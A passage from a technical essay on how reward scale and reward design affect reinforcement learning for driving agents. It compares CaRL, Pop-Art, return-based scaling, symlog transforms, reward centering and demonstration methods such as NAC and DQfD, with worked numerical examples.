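| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL with a summed reward | 93.9 | 93.1 |

The reward in the last row adds the factors for near-collisions, comfort and speeding to route completion, using the benchmark's own weights, instead of multiplying by them. Training also used twice as much data, a billion steps, which may explain some of the gain. But the agent did learn from a sum of terms with a mini-batch of 8,192 steps, and it did not get stuck.

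Their explanation is that a car in nuPlan cannot easily stay safe by standing still, because it starts each episode at the speed of the human driver in the recording, and replayed traffic can run into it if it stops. In CARLA, where a car can stand still safely, early tests with this kind of reward gave worse results. The danger seems to come from a sum that rewards a car for staying parked where parking is safe, rather than from the number of terms.

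A comparison with Gigaflow also supports a simple reward. According to Jaeger and colleagues, Gigaflow combined many reward terms, varied their weights at random during training, and learned from a trillion steps. It scored 93.8 in traffic that reacts to the car. Jaeger and colleagues reached nearly the same score with a thousandth of the steps, but the totals are hard to compare because Gigaflow counts the steps of every car in the scene.

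### Evidence from 2026

In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a reward of CaRL's form on a much larger model that drives from camera images. They first trained the model to imitate an expert, then let it learn small corrections from 100 million steps of driving. This reinforcement learning raised its driving score on the CARLA routes from 18.4 to 39.9, and the share of routes it completed successfully from zero to a quarter. The result shows that a route-completion reward can work at scale outside the original system. But the comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about whether a many-term reward would have done worse.

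*CAR-VLA* (2026) reports results that favour a reward with more terms. After supervised training, its model scored 88.5 on a driving benchmark. Reinforcement learning with a basic reward raised the progress score from 86.3 to 93.5, but lowered the scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping clear of other cars by 1.1 to 1.5 points. The total fell to 87.2. Adding a reward for the geometry of the path raised the total to 89.7, and adding one for the model's reasoning raised it to 90.3. The experiments did not vary the amount of data or the mini-batch, so they do not test the scaling claim.

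Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested a simple reward more broadly in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. They trained a PPO agent at scale with a reward that covers only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. They found that the reward needed almost no tuning, but that the agent ignored comfort and lane position and tended to overfit to the other drivers it met in training. They compared the agent with PDM, a rule-based planner, in traffic with eight kinds of driver. With every kind, the PPO agent scored higher in 1,000 scenes chosen for heavy interaction, while PDM scored higher in 1,000 random scenes, which were mostly easier.

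The PPO agent's overfitting to its training opponents is harder to judge. In the difficult scenes, it scored 59.5 among drivers trained like itself and 38.8 among cars that replayed human recordings, a drop of 35%. But PDM, which has no training opponents to overfit to, also did worse among the replayed cars, dropping 29% from 29.1 to 20.6. Much of the PPO agent's drop may have occurred because replayed cars never react, which makes them harder to drive among.

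Distelzweig and colleagues also argue that the nuPlan benchmark is too easy, since following the lane and checking for collisions is nearly enough for a top score. CaRL's 91 points on nuPlan are therefore weaker evidence than its results in CARLA.

Whether a car can learn from a simple reward may also depend on the algorithm. Jaeger and colleagues tried only PPO, which they chose because it adds up the rewards the car actually received over many steps. They expect that a reward with so little guidance could be harder to learn from using methods based on Q-learning, which rely more on their own estimate of the next state's value. Gao and colleagues used Q-learning with squared speed, so the result for CaRL might not apply to their car, even if that result is sound.

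## The case for making the learner insensitive to scale

CaRL's rewards never add up to more than 100 over a route, whereas a car rewarded for squared speed earns 900 in a single step at 30 metres per second. Researchers who hold the third view think designers should be free to use whatever units suit the task, and that the algorithm should be built to handle rewards of any size.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, give two reasons. One is that people want a single program that can learn many tasks, and different tasks come with different numbers. The other is that the numbers change during training. With γ = 0.99, a beginner that holds 5 metres per second has a value of 2,500, and an expert that holds 30 has a value of 90,000. If a designer divides the rewards by a constant that suits the beginner, the expert's values will be 36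 times too large.

### Clipping the reward

The best-known early remedy was a crude rule that replaced every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. The deep Q-network (DQN), a 2015 program from DeepMind, used it in learning to play many Atari games with the same settings.

Under this rule, every speed from 1 metre per second (a slow walk) upwards earns the same reward. In the earlier corner example with γ = 0.9, the open road is now worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Braking is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and holding speed into the wall is worth 1. Both actions earn the same immediate reward, so the agent chooses braking as soon as it gives the open road any positive value. But the task has changed, because the agent no longer earns more by driving faster than 1 metre per second.

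Atari games show the same loss of information. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points and eating a pellet earns 25, but DQN clips both rewards to 1. An agent trained on clipped rewards tries to collect rewards often, whatever their size. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where clipping makes every policy that hits at least one pin optimal.

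Ignoring the size of rewards is often a good way to play Atari games. When Schaul and colleagues compared several remedies in an agent with one value estimate, clipping rewards gave a clearly higher average score than the others. They attributed this to how the games award points. The advantage would not carry over to squared speed, where only the size of the reward distinguishes fast driving from slow driving.

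### Pop-Art

van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a replacement for clipping that leaves the rewards alone and rescales the network's targets. They called it Pop-Art, for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The program keeps a running average μ of the targets and a running average ν of their squares. When a new target Y arrives, it updates both and computes a new standard deviation σ:

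μ_new = (1 − β)μ + βY

ν_new = (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ_new = √(ν_new − μ_new²)

The step size β sets how quickly the averages change. The network learns to predict the normalised target, (Y − μ)/σ, and the program converts that prediction back to the original units by multiplying by σ and adding μ.

On its own, this would have a bad side effect. A change in μ and σ changes the converted estimate for every state, including states that have nothing to do with the new target. Pop-Art cancels the change by adjusting the last layer of the network. If that layer computes w·h + b, where h stands for the features from the layers below, the new weights are

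w_new = (σ/σ_new) × w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

Suppose γ = 0, so that each target is a single reward, and β = 0.1. The car's squared speed has so far averaged 360 with a standard deviation of 120. The car now reaches 30 metres per second for the first time, so the target is 900. The new mean is 0.9 × 360 + 0.1 × 900 = 414, and the new standard deviation is 198. The normalised target is (900 − 414)/198 = 2.45. It would have been 4.5 with the old statistics.

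In another state, w·h was −1 and b was 0, so the estimate was 360 − 120 = 240. With the new statistics and the old weights, it would become 414 − 198 = 216, although the agent has learned nothing about that state. After the adjustment, w·h is −0.606 and b is −0.273, so the estimate is 414 − 0.879 × 198 = 240 again.

Updating the statistics before the weights also ensures that the normalised size of a target, however large the target is, cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β). This limit is 3 for β = 0.1 and about 100 for β = 0.0001.

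van Hasselt and colleagues first tested this on a simple problem. A network had to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into ordinary ones, and once in every thousand examples the answer was 65,535. Without normalisation, the network needed a small learning rate to survive the rare large targets, so it learned the common ones slowly. Normalisation without the last-layer adjustment allowed a larger learning rate, but each large target spoiled the estimates for the small ones. With both parts of Pop-Art, the network did much better than in either of the other versions.

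They then trained Double DQN, a variant of DQN, on 57 Atari games and compared the typical length of the gradient in each game. With the raw rewards, the lengths for the middle 95% of games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate could suit them all. Clipping the rewards reduced the span to almost four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art, with unclipped rewards, reduced it to less than two.

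Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games, with a median difference of only +0.4%. The average difference was +34%, so some games must have improved a great deal. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. It did worse in other games, including Time Pilot. There it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and starts the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved. Over a long game, the clipped agent's safer play scored more. Both agents used γ = 0.99 and looked only a dozen or so seconds ahead, so the Pop-Art agent pursued the true rewards too short-sightedly.

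For squared speed, Pop-Art handles the scale and the large average, but it doesn't change the relative sizes of the differences between rewards. Going from 29 to 30 metres per second still raises the normalised target more than five times as much as going from 5 to 6. Pop-Art does avoid the danger that comes with subtracting a constant from the rewards, because the program adds μ back before it uses an estimate in a new target. The value after a crash is therefore still zero in the original units.

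### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues wanted a method with nothing to tune. Theirs divides each error, the difference between the target and the current estimate, by a number σ:

σ² = V[R] + V[γ] × E[G²]

V[R] is the variance of the rewards, and E[G²] is the average squared return. V[γ] is the variance of the discount factor, which varies because it drops to zero on the last step of an episode. The formula approximates the variance of the errors early in training, when the agent still knows little.

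More obvious divisors, such as the standard deviation of the rewards, fail in some cases. Suppose a car always drives at 20 metres per second and crashes after 100 steps. Its rewards are all 400, so their standard deviation is zero and can't be used as a divisor. The agent still makes errors, because it has to learn when the rewards will stop. The formula's second term keeps σ above zero in this case. With γ = 0.9, V[γ] is about 0.008 and E[G²] is about 13.8 million, so σ is about 333. If the agent expected 4,000 and the target at the crash is 400, dividing its error of −3,600 by σ gives about −10.8. With plain speed as the reward, σ is about 16.6, and the corresponding error of −180 also becomes about −10.8.

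Dividing by the standard deviation of the returns also fails, because it treats a sequence of returns that changes smoothly like one that jumps about, although the second is much harder for a network to learn. Dividing by the variance of the actual errors, which seems the most direct choice, would keep magnifying the remaining noise as the agent improved and its errors shrank.

The benefit of scaling depended on how many value estimates the network had to learn. On 57 Atari games, an agent with one value estimate did about as well without scaling as with it. Schaul and colleagues think the main reason is that the agent already used the optimiser Adam and had been tuned for these games. A second agent learned ten value estimates in one network, using five discount factors, each with clipped and unclipped rewards. Without scaling, the estimates with the largest errors dominated training, and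 the agent did little better than one with a single estimate. With scaling, its scores rose sharply. There was only one training run per game, but the gain appeared on all three overall measures.

They also found a weakness in Pop-Art. In the game Asterix, the score counter resets at a million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art's running averages adjusted quickly to these rare events, and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. Learning stayed stable with return-based scaling, which uses statistics from all the data the agent has seen. A designer who added the billion-point crash penalty from the earlier calculation to a racing simulator would create a similar spike.

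### Compressing large values

The methods so far are linear, apart from clipping, so they cannot change the ratio between a large difference and a small one. A compressing function can. Pohlen and colleagues used a signed square root with a small linear term:

h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.01x

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used a signed logarithm, which they call symlog:

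symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

Both functions accept negative numbers and have exact inverses. The table shows what each method does to a target as large as the squared speed. For return-based scaling, it shows the effect on an error of that size instead. The Pop-Art column uses the mean of 414 and standard deviation of 198 from the example above.

| Speed (m/s) | Squared speed | Clipped | Pop-Art | Return-based (÷ 333) | Signed square root | Symlog |
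|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.09 | 0.003 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 25 | 1 | −1.96 | 0.08 | 4.35 | 3.26 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | −1.59 | 0.30 | 10.05 | 4.62 |
| 20 | 400 | 1 | −0.07 | 1.20 | 23.02 | 5.99 |
| 30 | 900 | 1 | 2.45 | 2.70 | 38.02 | 6.80 |

Symlog reduces the ratio between 900 and 25 from 36 to about 2. It also shifts the emphasis from high speeds to low ones, since going from 5 to 6 metres per second now adds 0.35 and going from 29 to 30 adds 0.07. The signed square root comes closest to weighting the two steps equally, adding 1.09 and 1.59.

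Symlog compression helps less on an open road. There, a slow step might lower a value of 90,000 by 500, or 0.56%. Symlog stores that value as 11.41, and the same step lowers the stored number by less than 0.006, or about 0.05%, so the network's predictions have to be more precise to reflect the change.

### Transforming the reward or the value

A designer could apply one of these functions to each reward before the agent sees it, but that changes the agent's objective. The square root of squared speed is plain speed, which is a different reward with a different best policy. Symlog compresses large rewards even more than the square root does. In the earlier comparison, driving at 10 and then 45 metres per second earned more squared speed than holding 30 for two seconds. With symlog applied to each reward, the steady car earns 13.6 and the uneven one 12.2, so their order is reversed. This change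 is probably an improvement, but the designer didn't intend it.

Pohlen and colleagues transform the value instead. The network stores h(Q) in place of Q. To build a target, the program converts the next state's estimate back to the original units, adds the reward, and compresses the total again:

target = h(r + γ · max over a′ of h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

Because h is strictly increasing, the action with the highest compressed value also has the highest true value. Pohlen and colleagues proved that compressing values with h leaves the best policy unchanged when each action in a given state has only one possible outcome.

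When outcomes are random, the transform introduces a bias. With a squared-error loss, the network learns the average of the compressed values, which is lower than the compressed value of their average. Suppose that at the corner, where braking is worth 3,700, holding speed gets the car round 95 times in 100, for a value of 4,000, and otherwise puts it into the wall, for 400. Holding speed is worth 3,820 on average, so it is the better action. With symlog, the agent learns an average of 8.18, which converts back to only 3,565, so it brakes, which is more cautious than the reward justifies. With the signed square root, which compresses less, it learns the equivalent of 3,780 and still holds its speed.

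van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, describe the same effect for a third place where a program can apply such a function, the discounting of the next state's value. One action leads for certain to a state worth 1. The other leads with probability p to a state worth 2/p and otherwise ends the episode, so it is worth twice as much on average. With ordinary discounting, the agent always prefers the gamble. If the program replaces γv with (v + 1)^γ − 1, the agent can prefer the certain option when p is small. With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the certain option is worth 0.41 and the gamble 0.13.

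When outcomes are random, Pohlen and colleagues' proof that repeated updates settle on a fixed answer holds only if γ is below a limit, which is about 0.02 for their function. They used 0.999, so the proof doesn't cover their agent. The agent still learned stably on Atari with the help of a second loss, which keeps an update from changing the estimate for the next state too much.

The agent also learned from human demonstrations, and its larger version beat an average human player in 40 of 42 games. In tests on six games, the agent did significantly worse without the transform, and it also did much worse overall when Pop-Art replaced the transform. Pohlen and colleagues suggest that Pop-Art did badly because the demonstrations put very rewarding states into training from the beginning, before its running averages had adapted. If so, the same problem could affect a racing car that learns from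 an expert's fast laps. *Agent57* (2020), a later Atari agent, uses the same kind of transformed values.

### Predicting a range instead of a number

A network can avoid the bias by using a categorical value head, which divides the possible returns into bins and gives each bin a probability. The program then averages the bin positions, weighted by these probabilities, to estimate the return.

The critic in DreamerV3, the agent of Hafner and colleagues, predicts probabilities for a set of bins that are close together near zero and exponentially further apart at larger values. Suppose two neighboring bins are at 402 and 1,096. A target of 900 lies about 72% of the way between them, so the program sets the target probabilities to about 0.28 and 0.72, which makes the weighted average 900. The loss compares only probabilities, so a target of 90,000 does not produce a larger gradient than a target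 of 9. Because the program averages the bin positions in the original units, a risky action that leads to 4,000 with probability 0.95 and to 400 otherwise gets its correct value of 3,820.

DreamerV3 also makes its actor less sensitive to the scale of the rewards. It divides returns by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, so a fixed entropy bonus keeps roughly the same influence whether the designer rewards speed or squared speed. Using percentiles prevents a few extreme episodes from shrinking all the other returns. The program never divides by less than 1, because when rewards are rare the range may be almost zero, and dividing by it would amplify noise.

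With one set of settings, DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks and outperformed a well-tuned PPO in every group of tasks. Its improvement over earlier methods was especially large on tests of robustness to reward scale. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed curriculum. Only part of this success is due to its handling of scale, because DreamerV3 also learns a model of its environment and trains on experience simulated by that model. When Hafner and colleagues removed components one at a time on 14 tasks, a loss used to train the model mattered most, followed by the scaling of returns and then the categorical prediction.

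*Stop Regressing* provides a cleaner test, since it changes only how the network learns its values. It compares training with a squared-error loss to training with HL-Gauss, which spreads each target over several neighbouring bins. HL-Gauss did better in about three quarters of 60 Atari games, and in half of them it scored at least 10% higher. When each network learned 63 variants of Asteroids at once, the larger networks got worse late in training with a squared-error loss but kept improving with HL-Gauss.

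### Subtracting the average reward

Under squared speed, most of a good driver's value is the same everywhere. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, remove this common part by estimating the average reward per step and subtracting it from every reward. They rely on a standard result that splits the value of a state into two parts:

value = average reward/(1 − γ) + the state's advantage or disadvantage

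In their example, an agent moves round a loop of three states and earns 3 once per lap, an average of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 before centering, and 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01 after it. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 multiplies the original values by about 20 but barely changes the centered ones. For a car that drives at 30 metres per second with γ = 0.99, centering removes the 90,000 from the values, which makes the loss of 500 from a slow step easy to see.

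Naik and colleagues found that centering improved Q-learning at common discount factors and helped more as γ approached 1. Adding a constant to every reward again hurt ordinary methods but did not affect the centered ones. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* confirmed the benefit with neural networks. On its simulated robot tasks, centering raised the reward per step by an average of 8.5% to 158%, depending on the algorithm.

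Both sets of results come from tasks that never end, and centering depends on this. If a crash ended the episode, centering would subtract 400 from each reward of a car that had learned to hold 20 metres per second. Crashing became the better action at the corner once 367 was subtracted, so centering would make it better for the car to crash there.

In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) tried centering on a one-tenth-scale racing car. After a collision, a separate program backs the car away from the wall and the car drives on. One version of the learner treated a collision as the end of an episode. The other treated the collision and recovery as one long step and bootstrapped from the state where driving resumed. The researchers tested both versions with and without centering. These are the results on one simulated track, averaged over five training runs.

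| Treatment of a collision | Centering | Return in the test | Test drives that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of episode | No | 52.9 | 70% |
| End of episode | Yes | 18.2 | 23% |
| One long step | No | 47.4 | 50% |
| One long step | Yes | 139.7 | 3% |

With centering alone, the car did not learn to crash, but it drove at only 0.59 metres per second, under a limit of 3. The reward includes a collision penalty proportional to speed, which may explain why the car learned to drive slowly. Centering worked well only when the learner treated the drive as a single task that continues after each collision. This combination also had the highest return on two larger simulated circuits, though about 30% of its test drives there ended in a collision. With SAC as the learning algorithm, it improved results on two tracks but worsened them on the third.

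### Scores within a group of answers

Programs that train language models often rescale rewards too. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one question, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the same whether answers are marked out of 1 or out of 100. Rescaling also removes information about how much the answers differ. Rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 become −1 and +1, just as rewards of 0 and 1 do, so a trivial difference or noise in the marking can have as much influence as the difference between right and wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to lopsided groups. If one answer in eight is right, its rescaled reward is 2.65, but if four are right, each gets 1. When all the answers get the same reward, the standard deviation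 is zero, so programs usually add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing zero by zero. The rescaled rewards are then all zero, and the model learns nothing from that question, whether its answers were all right or all wrong.

### What rescaling leaves out

None of these methods gives the agent any information about the road. At the corner, an untrained agent's first targets are still 100 for braking and 400 for holding its speed. Return-based scaling reduces the resulting errors to 0.30 and 1.20, and symlog turns the targets into 4.62 and 5.99. Either way, the agent prefers to hold its speed until it has learned what return to expect beyond the corner.

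Compression can even delay this. When the agent moved each estimate a tenth of the way towards its target, it needed nine steps on the open road to pass the threshold for braking. If it stores symlog values in a table and moves those a tenth of the way, it needs 25 steps. A neural network might avoid this delay, because smaller targets allow a higher learning rate, but the agent would still need the same kind of experience.

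Pop-Art and return-based scaling also do not change which policy is best. If the best policy under the reward is to circle in a car park, a better learner is more likely to find it. Honda and colleagues used the reward to discourage collisions, rather than relying on the learner alone, by subtracting ten times the car's speed whenever it hits a wall.

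## The case for demonstrations, and the squared-speed experiment

A recording of another driver who brakes at the corner and drives on would give an untrained car experience of the road beyond it, which rescaling the reward cannot do. The argument for demonstrations is that a good driver's record contains a lot that nobody has managed to write into a reward.

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) add a practical argument in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. A designer who wants to control a data centre or a real car often has no accurate simulator, so the agent has to perform acceptably from its first action. But there are usually logs of an earlier human or automatic controller doing the same job.

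The simplest way to use the logs is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the driver's action from the state, without using the reward. It has two weaknesses. A small steering error can take the car to a place the recorded driver never visited, where the network has no examples to copy. Even a perfect copy would drive no better than the driver. When Hester and colleagues trained networks purely by imitation on 42 Atari games, the networks scored below the human demonstrator in every game.

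If the recording also includes the reward at each step, the agent could learn from it by ordinary Q-learning and perhaps become better than the driver. But Q-learning does badly on recordings of good driving.

### Why good driving is not enough for Q-learning

In the corner example, with squared speed as the reward and γ = 0.9, the recorded driver always brakes at the corner, for a discounted return of 3,700, and holds 20 metres per second on the open road, for a discounted return of 4,000. The recording contains no example of a car holding its speed into the wall.

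Q-learning computes targets only for the actions in the recording, which doesn't include holding speed at the corner. The estimate for that action therefore comes only from the network's shared weights. Holding speed was worth 4,000 everywhere else, so the network may well produce about 4,000 here too. The agent would then hold speed and hit the wall instead of braking. More training on the same recording won't help, because the estimate for braking is already correct and there is no target for holding speed at the corner.

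The general reason, according to Gao and colleagues, is that a good driver's states nearly all have high values, so the network can fit the recording by learning that these states are good, without learning which actions keep the car in them.

Hester and colleagues point out that bootstrapping then spreads the error. The target for a step uses the highest estimate in the next state. One step before the corner, the target should be 400 + 0.9 × 3,700 = 3,730, but the agent computes 400 + 0.9 × 4,000 = 4,000. An agent that only studies recordings never discovers the mistake, because it would have to drive for itself and eventually crash to do so.

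### Deriving Normalized Actor-Critic

Gao and colleagues propose Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC), a pure reinforcement learning method. It uses the same update for recordings and for the agent's own driving, with no separate term that rewards copying the recorded driver.

Like SAC, NAC adds an entropy bonus with temperature α to the reward, so we can write its policy as

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

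The probabilities have to add up to 1, and this determines V:

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α), summing over all actions a

V is a soft version of the maximum and is always at least as large as the highest Q-value. In the paper's setting, with nine actions and α = 0.1, it exceeds the highest Q-value by at most 0.1 × log 9, or 0.22. One network computes the Q-values, and the two formulas turn them into a policy and a state value.

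The next step is to find out how the network's weights should change. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to how far its result exceeds some baseline b. Let Q̂ = r + γV(s′) be the target for the action taken. The reward then contributes

(Q̂ − b) × ∇log π

The entropy bonus contributes, on average, −α log π × ∇log π. From the formula for the policy, α log π equals Q − V, so this is −(Q − V) × ∇log π. If we choose V as the baseline, the two contributions add up to

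(Q̂ − V − Q + V) × ∇log π = (Q̂ − Q) × ∇log π

Finally, log π = (Q − V)/α, so ∇log π = (∇Q − ∇V)/α. Leaving out the constant 1/α gives the actor update, the direction in which NAC moves the weights:

actor: (Q̂ − Q) × (∇Q − ∇V)

The derivation is approximate, because it ignores the fact that a new policy also takes the car to different states.

A second update, for the critic, moves V towards its own target V̂, which is the average of Q̂ over the policy's actions plus α times the entropy:

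critic: (V̂ − V) × ∇V

Soft Q-learning, which is Q-learning with the same entropy bonus, would use (Q̂ − Q) × ∇Q. NAC's actor update differs only by the extra term −∇V. ∇V is the average of the gradients of all the Q-values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so subtracting it pushes down every action's value, especially for the actions the agent currently favours. The recorded action's value still rises overall when its target is above its estimate, because ∇Q outweighs that action's share of ∇V.

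Strictly speaking, both updates require actions chosen by the agent's own policy, but a recording contains another driver's actions. The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each recorded step by how much more or less likely the agent would have been to take that action than the driver was. Gao and colleagues tried this but left the weights out after getting consistently worse results, possibly because the weights made the gradients too noisy.

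### One update with three actions

Suppose the agent can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and its estimates for these actions are 1, 2 and 0, respectively. Each action has its own entry in a table, α = 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The recorded driver brakes, and the target for braking is 4.

The exponentials of the three estimates are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so V is log 11.11 = 2.41. The error for braking is 4 − 1 = 3. The recording includes only the result of braking, so the critic's target uses that result in place of the average over all actions. Adding the entropy of 0.83 gives V̂ = 4.83, and the critic's error is 4.83 − 2.41 = 2.42.

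| | Brake (recorded) | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the update | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Change from the actor update | +0.23 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Change from the critic update | +0.06 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| NAC, total change | +0.29 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Soft Q-learning, total change | +0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The actor update subtracts 0.20 from the estimate for holding speed, and the critic update adds most of it back. In a table like this one, the two updates together lower the estimates of unrecorded actions only while the recorded action's estimate is below the average estimate under the current policy. Here the recorded action's estimate is 1 and the average is 1.58.

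The same thing happens at the corner, where Q-learning got stuck. Braking had the correct value of 3,700, and holding speed had the wrong value of 4,000. Q-learning changes nothing because the error for braking is zero. With α = 0.1, NAC computes V as 4,000 and its target as 3,700, so the critic update lowers the estimate for holding speed. In a table, that estimate would stop falling once the two actions were about level. The arithmetic explains why the estimate falls, but whether braking ends up clearly ahead depends on how the network shares its weights between states.

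NAC also has some protection against bad demonstrations, whereas a method that only copies the driver would copy the driver's mistakes. If the recorded driver does something foolish and the target is below the estimate, the error is negative, and the actor update lowers the value of the recorded action and raises the values of the others.

### DQfD and its fixed margin

The main rival in the experiments was DQfD, which Hester and colleagues had published a year earlier. It keeps Q-learning and adds a second loss that favours the driver's choices:

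imitation loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the recorded action, and m(a) is a margin of 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the recorded action is braking, with an estimate of 3.0, and the estimate for holding speed is 2.5, the loss is (2.5 + 0.8) − 3.0 = 0.3. Training pushes the two estimates apart until the one for braking is at least 0.8 higher, and then the loss is zero.

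DQfD adds this imitation loss to two Q-learning losses, one with a one-step target and one with a ten-step target. All three losses have a weight of 1. It also adds a small penalty on large network weights. The agent trains on the recordings for 750,000 mini-batches before it starts acting. After that, it learns from both its own steps and the recorded ones, but the imitation loss applies only to the recorded steps.

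Imitation alone would not be enough, because it constrains only the ranking of actions within a state. The values in one state would be unrelated to those in the next, so the agent could not keep improving by Q-learning.

The margin of 0.8 was meant for rewards of modest size. Hester and colleagues replaced each reward with its signed logarithm (symlog) instead of clipping it.

For each Atari game, a person recorded between 5,574 and 75,472 steps of play. During its first million steps, DQfD scored higher than a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games, and that agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the best human recording in 14 games. In tests on two games, removing the imitation loss made the agent start with much lower scores and improve more slowly, which is consistent with the argument that Q-learning alone cannot learn much from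 good demonstrations.

### The driving experiments of 2018

Gao and colleagues compared the two methods mainly in Torcs, on an oval track with two lanes. The network received the four most recent images together, so it could judge speed as well as position. For most of the tests the reward was much more informative than squared speed:

reward = (cos θ − sin θ − d) × speed, or −10 if the car is damaged in that step

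θ is the angle between the car and the road (presumably always counted as positive), and d is the distance from the lane centre divided by the lane width. A car that drives straight along the centre at 20 metres per second earns 20. If it points 10 degrees off and is a fifth of a lane width from the centre, it earns 12.2.

The demonstrations came from a driver that had learned by Q-learning. It drove for 300,000 steps, nearly 17 hours at five steps a second, and chose a random action 1% of the time to vary its driving a little. Each method first learned from this recording alone and then drove on its own. The results are averages over ten training runs.

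NAC scored highest after learning from the recording and reached its peak fastest once it could drive. DQfD showed a similar pattern with lower scores. Behaviour cloning learned well from the recording, but its score dropped sharply when Gao and colleagues used the cloned network as the starting point for Q-learning. The network's outputs were scores for predicting the driver's action, so they were meaningless as estimates of future reward. Q-learning and soft Q-learning failed to learn from the recording.

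Almost all the methods eventually learned to drive by practice, including Q-learning with no demonstrations. So with this reward, the recorded demonstrations mainly let the agent skip a long initial period of bad driving. Fuchs and colleagues later beat the best human laps in Gran Turismo without demonstrations, so a designer with a good simulator and a good reward may not need them.

Further tests varied the quality, the amount and the source of the demonstrations.

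| Demonstrations | NAC compared with DQfD |
|---|---|
| About 150,000 steps from three non-expert people | Lower at first, soon higher |
| Trained driver that picks its worst action 30%, 50% or 80% of the time | Much less affected by the bad actions |
| 10,000 steps, about half an hour | About the same |
| Grand Theft Auto V, a game with traffic and more varied scenery | Higher, both from the recording and after driving |

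NAC's advantage is clearest in the tests with deliberately bad actions, which suit its design. A small grid world showed the same difference. Two paths led to a goal, and the demonstrations used only the longer one. After learning from the demonstrations, both NAC and DQfD took the longer path. Once they began learning from their own actions, NAC found the shorter path, but DQfD's imitation loss kept it on the longer one.

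### The squared-speed test

Gao and colleagues then asked whether NAC needed such an informative reward. They replaced it with the square of the car's speed in any direction, which removed the terms for heading and lane position and the penalty for damage. They repeated only the first stage of training, in which the agents learn from demonstrations alone.

NAC again did best at convergence, and DQfD's performance deteriorated severely. The paper presents this result in a graph, with two sentences of comment and no numbers in the text.

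The graph's caption refers back to the earlier comparison, which plotted average total reward, but neither the caption nor the text specifies whether the total is in squared speed or in the original reward. A high total in the original reward would show that the car kept to its lane even though its training reward did not depend on lanes, whereas a high total in squared speed would show only that the car went fast for a long time. On a narrow oval that probably requires some care at the bends, but the car could still have scraped the walls or wandered between lanes.

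DQfD's decline is surprising at first, because imitation does not use the reward. A network trained only to imitate would drive the same way whether the designer rewarded speed, squared speed or nothing. If the recorded driving was as good as before, the new reward must have hurt performance through the Q-learning losses, which train the same network as the imitation loss.

A plausible explanation is that the Q-values were so large that the fixed margin had little effect. The table compares the margin with the numbers the network has to learn under three rewards, assuming the car drives at 20 metres per second and γ = 0.99, the discount factor in these experiments.

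| Reward | Value of driving at 20 | Value lost by one step at 10 | DQfD's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared speed | 40,000 | 300 | 0.8 |
| Speed | 2,000 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Logarithm of 1 + squared speed | 599 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

With the logarithmic reward, the margin is about half the reward lost by a slow step. With raw squared speed, it is less than 1/300 of the reward lost, and a 1% error in the value of the road is 500 times the margin. Even if the imitation loss puts the driver's action ahead by 0.8, the next few Q-learning updates can easily reverse the order.

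The gradients differ in size too. The imitation loss has the same gradient with respect to the two estimates it changes however large the rewards are, whereas the gradients of the Q-learning losses grow with their errors. Clipping would not restore the balance, because it scales down both parts of the gradient by the same factor. Gao and colleagues clipped gradients at 10. If the Q-learning part of a gradient has length 400 and the imitation part has length 1, clipping reduces the imitation part to about 0.025.

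NAC has no fixed margin. In the worked example, it lowers the Q-value of an unrecorded action by an amount that depends on a difference between Q-values, so the correction grows with the rewards. Its temperature is fixed at 0.1, so larger rewards make its policy nearly deterministic, but that may do little harm when the aim is to follow a good driver.

All of this is inference. Gao and colleagues did not vary the margin or rescale squared speed, and they do not report which margin they gave DQfD or whether they kept its logarithmic rewards. If they did keep them, the Q-values would have been modest and the explanation would be much weaker. An easy, direct test would be to train DQfD on squared speed divided by 400, with everything else unchanged, and see whether its performance recovers.

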